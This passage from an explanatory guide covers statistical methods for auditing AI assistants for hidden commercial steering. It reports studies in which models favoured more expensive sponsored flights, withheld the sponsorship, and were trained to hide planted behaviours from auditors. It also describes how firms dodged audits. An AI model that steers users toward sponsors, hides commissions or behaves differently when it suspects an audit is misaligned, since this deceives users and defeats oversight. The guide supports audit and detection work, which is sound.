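If both batches come from the same model, mixed pairs match as well as the other pairs do, and $D$ is close to zero. If pairs average 70 matching characters within the first batch, 74 within the second and 68 when mixed, $D$ is 70 + 74 − 2 × 68 = 8. We can interpret that value only by comparing it with the values of $D$ that the shuffling produces by chance. Kröger and Barkett's test for changed system prompts uses the same shuffling.

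Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered by storing the parameters less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4%. It also detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. So training a model to prefer Brand A might well show up in its answers to questions about something else, but so might any other training.

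The tests of commercial hosts used a stricter 1% threshold and were each repeated ten times, and a service was flagged if at least half the repeats found a difference. Perplexity's versions of all four Llama models were flagged. Coding and chat prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia prompts did.

### Later versions of the test

The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The auditor runs the reference model locally and collects 100 answers to the same prompt. The auditor then scores every answer, including the host's, by how improbable its words are under the reference model, and notes where the host's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere, so the ranks over 100 prompts should spread evenly.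 A cluster at one end indicates a different model.

The host would find it hard to recognise the audit because the prompts are real users' messages and it sees each one only once. The test was usually more sensitive than the older one, though neither could reliably detect the mildest compression of two of the three models. Zhu and colleagues also found a weakness in matching characters by position. When one host left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, every character shifted by one place and the older test reported a difference in every trial. With the space restored, it reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

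Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, removed most of the randomness instead. A model's software picks each token using random numbers set by a starting value called a *seed*. If the host and the auditor use the same seed, they should get almost the same text, and over 98% of tokens did match. The method could detect heavy compression of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. But the auditor has to know the seed or switch the randomness off, which consumer apps normally don't allow.

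Both 2025 methods also need the reference model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text from a trusted copy of the model, such as the one behind the developer's own API. The test asks each system to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compares how often each option comes up. The 250 requests cost less than five cents for each of the four models priced, and the test clearly separated nearly all of 240 pairings of 16 models.

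That sensitivity also means that a model can fail the test when only its settings have changed. When Miao and colleagues made small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the output limit, some models often failed. With larger changes, such as adding a persona or a long irrelevant text before the question, GPT-6 Sol failed every time.

### Why an independent reference always fails

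These tests check whether two systems are identical, but we already know that an assistant and an independent reference differ. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with 13 models, the test distinguished different models in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family. Comparing ChatGPT with Olmo would therefore give a tiny p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance alone) whether OpenAI sold every recommendation or none, and collecting more answers would only make it smaller.

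A test on whole texts is informative when the reference has the same weights as the assistant, as with DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model, or when it is the same assistant at an earlier date. With an independent reference, the auditor has to compare something more specific, such as how often each system recommends Brand A.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose an assistant names Brand A in 25% of its answers and the reference does so in 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

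$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.8416\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from each system. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.8416 from the 80% power. The top works out at 2.734 and the bottom at 0.0025, so $n$ is 1,094. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind.

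With 200 answers per system, the chance of detecting the five-point gap would be about 22%. The number of answers needed depends mostly on the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. In the running-shoe example from the beginning, detecting the 17-point gap between 62% and 45% would take 134 answers from each system. Detecting the 4 points that came from steering would take about 2,350 from each, even if the auditor somehow had the unsteered assistant to compare with.

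A significant result here means that the assistant differs from this particular reference. The example with four references covered the separate question of whether it differs more than unsteered models usually do.

### Repeated answers

The 1,094 answers have to be independent, which in practice means asking 1,094 different questions. Auditors usually have fewer questions and ask each one several times. A repeated question adds less information than a new one, because an assistant that names Brand A the first time someone asks about marathon shoes will probably name it the second time too.

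The *within-question correlation*, $\rho$, measures this. It is 1 if repeats always agree and 0 if they agree no more than answers to different questions. With $m$ answers per question, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 5.5, from 1,094 to about 6,000, or roughly 600 questions asked ten times each.

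The 0.5 is only an assumption, and the true correlation varies a lot. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalysed five studies of brand recommendations, measuring how many brands each answer named. For 250 different questions, the reported reliability implies a correlation of about 0.83. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, it implies only 0.07, with wide uncertainty. Correlations in that range raise the 1,094 answers to between about 1,800 and 9,200. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.98 over ten repeats, but its models were imitating people answering surveys, so it is a loose guide to shopping advice.

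The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of repeats. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that uses the method commercially, withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data. The paper now advises running a pilot and calculating the number of repeats from its results, which seems right. It also reports that, in simulations, five answers to a single question gave a 15–19% chance of detecting even a large difference in the number of brands, and 80% power required 15 to 25 answers.

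Ignoring the correlation between related questions makes results look more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated *standard errors*, which measure how far a result is likely to be off by chance, with and without allowing for this correlation. On a maths test that puts the same questions in several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that ignored the correlation. Ignoring it for translated shopping questions would also make the standard error too small.

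### Pairing by question

Both the assistant and the reference model will name Brand A more often for some questions than for others. If Brand A specialises in marathon shoes, both will name it often for marathons and rarely for trail running. Comparing their answers to each question removes this shared variation.

The calculation is simple. For each question, the auditor subtracts the reference's rate from the assistant's to get a difference $d$, then averages the differences:

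$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{q}}$$

Here $q$ is the number of questions and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The gap is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The test counts each question once, however many times the auditor asked it, so repeated answers don't inflate the sample size. If some questions are translations of one another, the auditor can average their results first and count them as one question.

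To plan the audit, the auditor also needs a guess at $r$, the correlation between the two systems' underlying rates across questions. Pairing reduces the multiplier to about $1 + (m-1)\rho - m\rho r$. The table applies this formula to the gap between 25% and 20%, with $\rho$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0.8. All figures are per system, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Answers per question | Questions, unpaired | Answers, unpaired | Questions, paired | Answers, paired |
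|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 660 | 660 |
| 2 | 820 | 1,640 | 380 | 770 |
| 5 | 660 | 3,280 | 220 | 1,090 |
| 10 | 600 | 6,020 | 160 | 1,640 |

With ten repeats, pairing reduces the number of answers needed by nearly three-quarters. The reduction is smaller if the systems agree less about which questions suit Brand A. If $r$ were 0.5, the last figure would be about 3,280. Miller recommends pairing because it improves precision without requiring more data, but understates the gain in one example. Pairing halves the variance in that example according to the paper's formula, but the text gives a reduction of one third.

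New questions are always more informative than repeats, so repeats make sense mainly when good questions are scarce. With the 117 questions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked three times each, a paired test could detect a gap of about 8 points on the same assumptions. Detecting a 5-point gap with those questions would take about 72 answers per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction between noise from the choice of questions and noise from the answers, and repeats reduce only the second kind.

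Miller warns against turning down the reference model's randomness to avoid repeats. This makes the model give the same answer every time, but it can also change the average. In one example, a true rate of 67% becomes 75%, which in an audit would create an 8-point gap unrelated to steering.

### Testing 200 brands

If the auditor has no particular brand in mind and tests 200 brands at the 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance. An accusation based on the most striking of these would probably be false.

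The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each brand is then tested at the 0.025% level, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.66. Detecting 25% against 20% takes about 2,830 independent answers per system, or about 15,600 with ten unpaired repeats per question. The correction adds less work than it might seem to, because each answer can be checked for all 200 brands.

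*evalci* offers two alternatives. *Holm's method* sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/200, the next with 5%/199 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and sometimes flags more brands. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient and aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged brands to 5%. If it flags 20 brands, about one may be a false alarm. That is acceptable for a list of brands to investigate, but Holm's method is safer for a public accusation.

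An auditor who names one brand before the audit doesn't need the correction. The auditor does need a dated record of that choice, because anyone can claim afterwards to have suspected Brand A from the start.

### Testing whether the gap has changed

Suppose the assistant and the reference both name Brand A in 20% of answers in spring. By autumn, the assistant's rate is 27% and the reference's is 22%. A difference-in-differences comparison gives

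$$(27 - 20) - (22 - 20) = 5 \text{ points}$$

The two points that the reference gained might come from good reviews that both systems found on the web. Subtracting those two points from the assistant's rise leaves the part that the reference didn't share. This works only if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The auditor can check this by seeing whether they moved together in earlier rounds.

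The reference model has to be able to react to events. An open model with fixed weights and no web search will name Brand A equally often in spring and autumn, whatever reviewers write in between. Auditors can use it to check that their questions and scoring haven't changed, but because its own change is zero, subtracting that from the assistant's change doesn't correct for the effect of new reviews.

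Comparing two systems across two rounds uses four estimated rates instead of two, so the result is noisier. With these figures, detecting a five-point change takes about 2,160 independent answers per system in each round, or about 8,600 in total, compared with about 2,200 for a single comparison. Using the same questions in both rounds reduces the number needed, because lasting differences between questions cancel out.

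Extra answers can't make up for too few rounds. If the assistant's rate normally drifts by four points from month to month, a five-point change between one round before an event and one round after it is unremarkable, even with a million answers in each. An auditor who expects an event such as the start of advertising should collect several rounds both before and after it.

Between rounds, a cheaper test can help detect when a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts at which two possible first words are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model then noticeably shifts how often each word appears, so a few answers are enough to reveal it. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only text. It found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days,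 one of which matched a host's announcement that it had replaced the model. An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), followed 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes.

Like Kröger and Barkett's test, such alarms only show the auditor when to ask again. They also run through APIs, where the user can control the randomness, so they may miss changes that affect only the consumer product.

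### What a null result means

An audit will usually produce a null result if the assistant treats Brand A impartially, but also if the sample is too small. Suppose that, in 200 answers from each system, Brand A's rate is 23% for the assistant and 20% for the reference. The 3-point gap isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +11 points, so the assistant could still favour Brand A substantially.

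Steering that happens only in certain conversations is much harder to detect. If the shift from 20% to 25% occurs in one conversation in a hundred, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, to 20.05%. Because the effect is a hundred times smaller, the auditor needs roughly ten thousand times as many answers, about ten million from each system. At Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 queries every three hours, collecting the assistant's answers would take about 23 years. If the auditor correctly guesses which conversations are affected and tests only those, 1,094 answers from each system are again enough.

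Suppose the auditor looks for something that should never happen, such as an assistant recommending a shoe that is both worse and more expensive than the alternative, and finds no cases in 300 independent answers. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a rate of up to 1% remains plausible. Dividing three by the number of answers gives approximately the same upper limit. If the 300 answers come from asking 30 questions ten times each, with a within-question correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent answers, and the limit rises to about 5%.

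To claim that there is no meaningful gap, the auditor has to state how large a gap would matter before seeing the data, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to pass. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If both systems really name Brand A in 20% of answers, an 80% chance of ruling out gaps above five percentage points requires about 1,100 independent answers per system. Reducing the margin to two points raises that number to about 6,850.

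*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that fixes these margins in advance. The test also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference found would be a false alarm. This check is easy to add to an audit by splitting the reference model's answers to each question into two groups and comparing them as if they came from different systems.

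Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the assistant resembles the reference, and a mismatch between the two can still hide steering.

### Searching for steering nobody has predicted

All these tests require the auditor to decide in advance what to count. But steering might take a form that no one has thought of, such as mentioning durability only when discussing Brand B. A language model can read pairs of answers and propose differences like this, though some of its proposals will be noise. The auditor therefore splits the questions into two halves, uses one to generate proposals and tests them on the other. All answers to a question have to stay in the same half, or the test would partly reuse the evidence that suggested the proposal.

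Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline of this kind. They group prompts by topic, and for each topic a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one difference. They then give another model that description and a new answer, without indicating which system wrote the answer, and the model scores how well it fits each side of the difference. Finally, they test statistically whether the scores separate the two systems, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of descriptions.

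The system was tested by comparing a Gemini model with 36 versions of it, each given a different personality through hidden instructions. In all four runs for every personality, the system produced at least one correct description from prompts about other topics. On average, 65% of those topics led to a correct description. This is encouraging for detecting a hidden system prompt, although a personality probably affects more answers than a preference for one shoe brand would.

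The system also found differences that nobody had planted. After the researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about the capital of Albania, its answers tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire had shown almost no change. Whether a search finds anything depends on the questions. In a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 differences proposed from questions about personality and values passed the test, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects.

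Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) show this even more clearly in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They used 1,000 real chatbot prompts to generate descriptions of how models differ and 500 others to test them. One model had extra training on risky financial advice, and both search methods they compared found that it gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, about 17 of the 500, but it identified the right model every time it applied. Another model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither method detected this. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers.

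Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods aren't yet reliable enough to serve as safety audits on their own. An independent reference adds another problem, because the search will find many real differences that have nothing to do with money. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a close relative that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. An auditor would have to pick out any differences that could benefit a seller, then test them again on new questions. The search is cheap, at about nine cents per proposal in Pope and colleagues' study. A thousand shopping questions would be a better place to start than a thousand general ones.

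## Trying the method on assistants known to be steered

An auditor can test whether an audit detects steering by running it on a *positive control*, an assistant they have steered on purpose. Medical laboratories similarly include a sample that contains the virus they are testing for in a batch of tests.

### How to run a positive control

1. Choose an open-weight model that isn't in the reference panel, and set it up as much like the deployed assistant as possible, with a system prompt and web search.
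2. Draw a sponsor at random from the list of brands, so that the result doesn't depend on the popularity of one hand-picked brand.
3. Tell one copy of the model to favour the sponsor. Give a second copy a harmless instruction of similar length, such as a preference for short paragraphs.
4. Have a colleague label the two copies, so that the people who run the audit don't know which is which.
5. Run the full audit on both copies, with the planned questions, scorer and statistical test.
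6. Repeat with other sponsors and with weaker steering.

The *detection rate* is the share of steered copies that the audit flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unsteered copies that it flags. The *smallest detectable dose* is the weakest steering that the audit flags at least 80% of the time.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In the running-shoe example, the assistant would have named Brand A 13 percentage points more often than the reference even without steering. With 1,000 independent answers from each system, a simple test for any difference from the reference would flag both the steered assistant and its unsteered copy practically every time. Testing against the normal spread among a panel of reference models avoids most of these false alarms but misses weaker steering.

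The auditor can vary the dose of steering by giving the sponsor instruction in only some conversations. Suppose the unsteered copy names the sponsor in 20% of answers and the fully steered copy in 40%. The table shows how often the auditor would detect the steering by comparing 1,000 independent answers with 1,000 archived ones from the unsteered copy, if chance were the only source of error.

| Conversations with the instruction | Sponsor's rate | Expected share of audits that flag it |
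|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% (false alarms) |
| 5% | 21% | 9% |
| 10% | 22% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | over 99% |

The positive control then shows whether the real audit performs this well. If the audit detects the 25% dose only four times in ten, something besides chance, perhaps the scorer, is weakening the signal.

Measuring these rates precisely takes many trial audits. If the audit flags 34 of 40 steered copies and 2 of 40 unsteered ones, the estimates are 85% and 5%, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 70–94% and 1–17%. Open models are cheap enough to run that the main constraint on running more trials is time.

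### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran the sponsored-flight experiment mentioned earlier. Each of 23 models played a booking site's assistant. The system prompt suggested prioritising certain airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the model. The user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial and ran 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

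Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The same instruction therefore steers some models much more than others, so the auditor has to measure the strength of the steering from the answers.

Changing a prompt's wording is an unreliable way to vary the strength of the steering. Two rewordings with the same meaning made no significant difference on average. But when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to serve only the customer, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it much less often than before, even when told to serve only the company.

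The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). An auditor who always poses as a student on a tight budget could miss much of the steering.

In a second test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, so checking those details would not have exposed the steering. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus rarely recommended the sponsored flight in the first test, but in this one it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

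### Errors that a positive control can catch

*Just Ask for a Table*, by Maier and colleagues, repeats these experiments with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The first attempt contained three errors that produced no warning:

- The scoring model had a limit of 64 tokens and used them all on reasoning before it reached a verdict. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. With a higher limit, the same scorer put it at 65%.
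- Some models returned their answers in a data field meant for reasoning, so the program saved blank replies.
- The scorer could read the models' private reasoning, found the word "sponsor" there, and concluded that the user had seen it. The measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was 3%. In the corrected results it averaged 72% for the open models.

The first error alone could have led an auditor to clear a heavily steered assistant. A positive control would have exposed it, because 4.7% is suspiciously low for a model told to favour sponsors. Reading a few answers would then have shown that the scorer was wrong. A positive control might not expose an error that affects only the deployed assistant, such as a fault in saving its web pages.

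The results also depended on the scorer. On the same 1,000 replies, three scoring models put the sponsored share at 47%, 65% and 71%, so a detection rate measured with one scorer doesn't apply to an audit that uses another.

The replication supports the main finding, but some of its figures are less certain than they look. It reports that both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. However, the scoring program counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if the reply warned against one. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated this overcount at below 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%, even if they found no errors.

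They also report that their estimate of GPT-3.5's baseline tendency, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. But the two figures appear to be on different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%, while the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities.

Maier and colleagues also tested whether users can protect themselves. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. But in the same request, the user also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table reduced the rate to 2.4%, so the table probably added little. An auditor whose questions all contain requests like these could miss steering that affects ordinary users.

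In the same study, telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines cut the rate from 46.9% to 3.7%. An auditor could ask each question with and without such a sentence. If Brand A's rate drops sharply in the assistant but not in the reference model, a hidden instruction is a plausible cause. The added sentence probably wouldn't undo a preference that comes from training or from the search engine. The auditor should try this test on planted copies first.

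### Commissions and drug advertisements

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) measures a weaker effect in travel sales. A language model plays a traveller who considers the same package of flights and hotels twice, once from a message by an AI travel agent that knows the commissions and once from a plain list of facts. A fixed formula then turns the model's impressions into a decision to accept or decline.

Across 143 pairs, the agent's message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller, and by 3.50 points when a Llama model did. The first result was significant and the second wasn't. The test, called *McNemar's test*, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the message had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. The Llama result was a net change of five pairs, and even five changes that all went the same way would give

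$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.06$$

In a larger set of 270 pairs, eight decisions changed, all towards acceptance (p = 0.008). Liu sensibly treats this result as a supplement to the planned test.

Liu suggests reporting the first figure as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, but this would exaggerate the effect on typical travellers because the pairs were close calls, where a small push could change the decision. Also, a fluent message might sell more packages than a list of facts even if the agent knew nothing about commissions. A control copy with its own harmless instruction avoids that problem.

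Liu also checked whether the AI agents were working properly. By a strict measure, a Qwen agent hedged or refused in 55.9% of its messages, and a Llama agent leaked internal product codes in more than 80%. An auditor should check a planted copy in the same way, because a copy that mostly refuses to answer is a poor test of the method.

An advertisement can influence a model without any instruction to favour the product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study from Mount Sinai in New York that gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by doctors. The models received each case either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, they chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it.

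Detecting that average difference would take about 240 independent answers per condition, but the effect varied widely. In four instances, a model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French medical blog's account of the study, reports increases of more than 20 points for Google's models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models. An auditor who planted an ad in a resistant model would learn little about how well the audit detects this kind of steering.

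The models usually switched between medically acceptable treatments, so checking each answer against clinical guidelines would have missed the ad's influence. Comparing answers with and without the ad revealed it. Only 29.9% of a sample of written answers mentioned the ad.

The researchers put the ad directly into the model's input. OpenAI says its ad system is separate from the one that writes replies, so the study doesn't show that ads displayed beside ChatGPT's answers have the same effect.

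### What users notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice steering while they shop. The researchers had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time. This gave the researchers an unsteered rate without a reference model.

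Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. They scored detection as the share of the named books that were actually sponsored, with zero for people who noticed nothing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
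|---|---|---|
| Search page ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but its rate was still nearly double the search page's. The warning and labels had no significant effect on what people chose.

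In the concealed condition, 14.6% of participants reported some bias, and the published figures imply about 12% for the search page. The two systems would therefore have attracted similar numbers of complaints, even though the steering was far stronger in the chatbot. These participants also answered a direct question about bias, which ordinary users rarely get, so complaints would probably be rarer in real use.

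Sales figures would not have exposed the steering either. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. An audit that compares recommendation rates doesn't depend on users noticing the steering or regretting their choice.

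### Searching without knowing what to look for

A positive control usually tests for a known kind of steering. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) examines whether automated detectors can find hidden behaviour more generally. The team planted ten kinds of manipulation, including commercial and political, in two small open models. For each kind, they created 400 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour.

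The planted behaviour was obvious in a single answer, so this should have been an easy test. But simple classifiers often failed when the same manipulation appeared on a new topic. For several categories, their *F1 score*, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that used similar words. Language-model judges performed well under controlled conditions but became unreliable in more open-ended tests. More capable judges and reasoning models didn't solve the problem.

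Srivastav and colleagues emphasise that false alarms can overwhelm an auditor when manipulation is rare. Suppose an assistant favours 10 of 1,000 brands, and an audit detects 85% of the favoured brands but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The audit will flag eight or nine favoured brands and about 50 others, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 90% would be correct. Estimating a rate that low requires thousands of trials on unsteered copies of the assistant.

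In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that investigates a model through conversation. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. The agent then had to identify each model's hidden behaviour.

Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many pieces of text for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%, but it requires access that consumer apps don't provide. Even the chat-only agent could set the target's system prompt, which an outside auditor of ChatGPT's website can't do.

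Two of the planted behaviours resemble steering that would benefit an AI company. Chatting was enough for the agent to reliably find self-promotion, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary answers. The agent did much worse on a bias against AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool.

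The agent could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. An auditor held to that standard could make nine false accusations for each correct one. On the other hand, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, an older, small model, and a newer one would probably do better. But the main difference from a planned audit is that this agent had to guess the behaviour first. An auditor who already suspects a bias against AI regulation can send mirrored requests about AI laws to the assistant and a reference, without waiting for the subject to come up.

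### Planted steering and real steering

A high detection rate applies only to the kind of steering tested. An instruction that appears in every conversation and promotes a flight at twice the price is easy to detect. Real steering could be weaker, affect only a few conversations or come from training. It could also favour one of several equally good running shoes, so price would not reveal it.

The way steering is planted can greatly affect how often it is detected. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on their easiest group of models and 22.2% on their hardest, averaged across all its tools. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours but were trained differently. The researchers warn that behaviours that emerge less directly may be harder to find than planted ones. It's therefore best to plant steering in several places, such as the system prompt, the model's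 training and the search ranking, and report a separate detection rate for each.

The researchers supplied the instructions or ads themselves in these experiments, so the results don't show that any company is secretly steering a deployed assistant. Srivastav and colleagues did find examples of all ten kinds of manipulation in publicly available models, using prompts designed to bring them out. In their example of commercial manipulation, a small DeepSeek model was asked to choose between two car makers and wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which is strange wording but isn't evidence that anyone paid for it.

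The evidence review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* identified two consumer health studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices. Neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering, but two studies are only weak evidence that it is absent.

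## How firms can evade or distort an audit

The planted assistants treated the auditor like any other user. A company that profits from steering, or is merely worried about a regulator, might not. The known cases come from cars, taxis, advertising and a model leaderboard rather than shopping advice, but an assistant's operator could use the same tactics.

### Treating suspected auditors differently

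In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during normal driving. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the US and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

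Uber did something similar to individual people. In March 2017 The New York Times reported on Greyball, a tool Uber had used to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally in Portland, Oregon, and elsewhere. The app showed those officials cars that didn't exist, or drivers cancelled on them. Uber said the tool denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who helped officials set up stings. Within days the company banned the use of Greyball against local regulators, and US prosecutors later opened a criminal investigation.

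An assistant's operator could hide commercial steering from auditors if it can tell them apart from customers. Audit accounts may be easy to identify because they tend to be new, ask only about shopping and send questions at a steady pace.

Companies also block automated accounts for reasons unrelated to audits. Bots send spam, overload servers, copy personal data and collect answers to train rival models. A blocked account is not evidence of steering. Blocking also harms an audit less than disguised answers do, because the auditor notices when the answers stop. The officials in Portland, by contrast, saw a map full of cars and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

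### Changing the system during the study

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual algorithm. The chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. But Facebook was making emergency changes to the algorithm at the time to reduce misinformation, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science*. The study may therefore have made the algorithm look better than it normally is.

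*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) lists Facebook's temporary election measures among the cases where an algorithm changed without notice during a study. That seems a little harsh, since Facebook had said publicly that it was taking them. The changes could distort the comparison whether or not anyone meant them to.

A reference model can't reveal steering that a firm suspends during an audit. Suppose an assistant names Brand A in 40% of answers before an audit, 25% during it and 40% afterwards, while the reference stays at 25%. An auditor who collects answers only during the audit will find no gap. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulators usually have to tell a company about an audit in advance, which gives it time to prepare. It would help to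 collect answers from before the announcement until after the audit officially ends.

### Shaping the data that auditors receive

Meta runs a public Ad Library, where anyone can search for ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any.

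Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. According to the company's documents, checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, so cleaning up the search results was presumably far cheaper. Meta later used the tactic in other countries, with a list of likely search terms for each.

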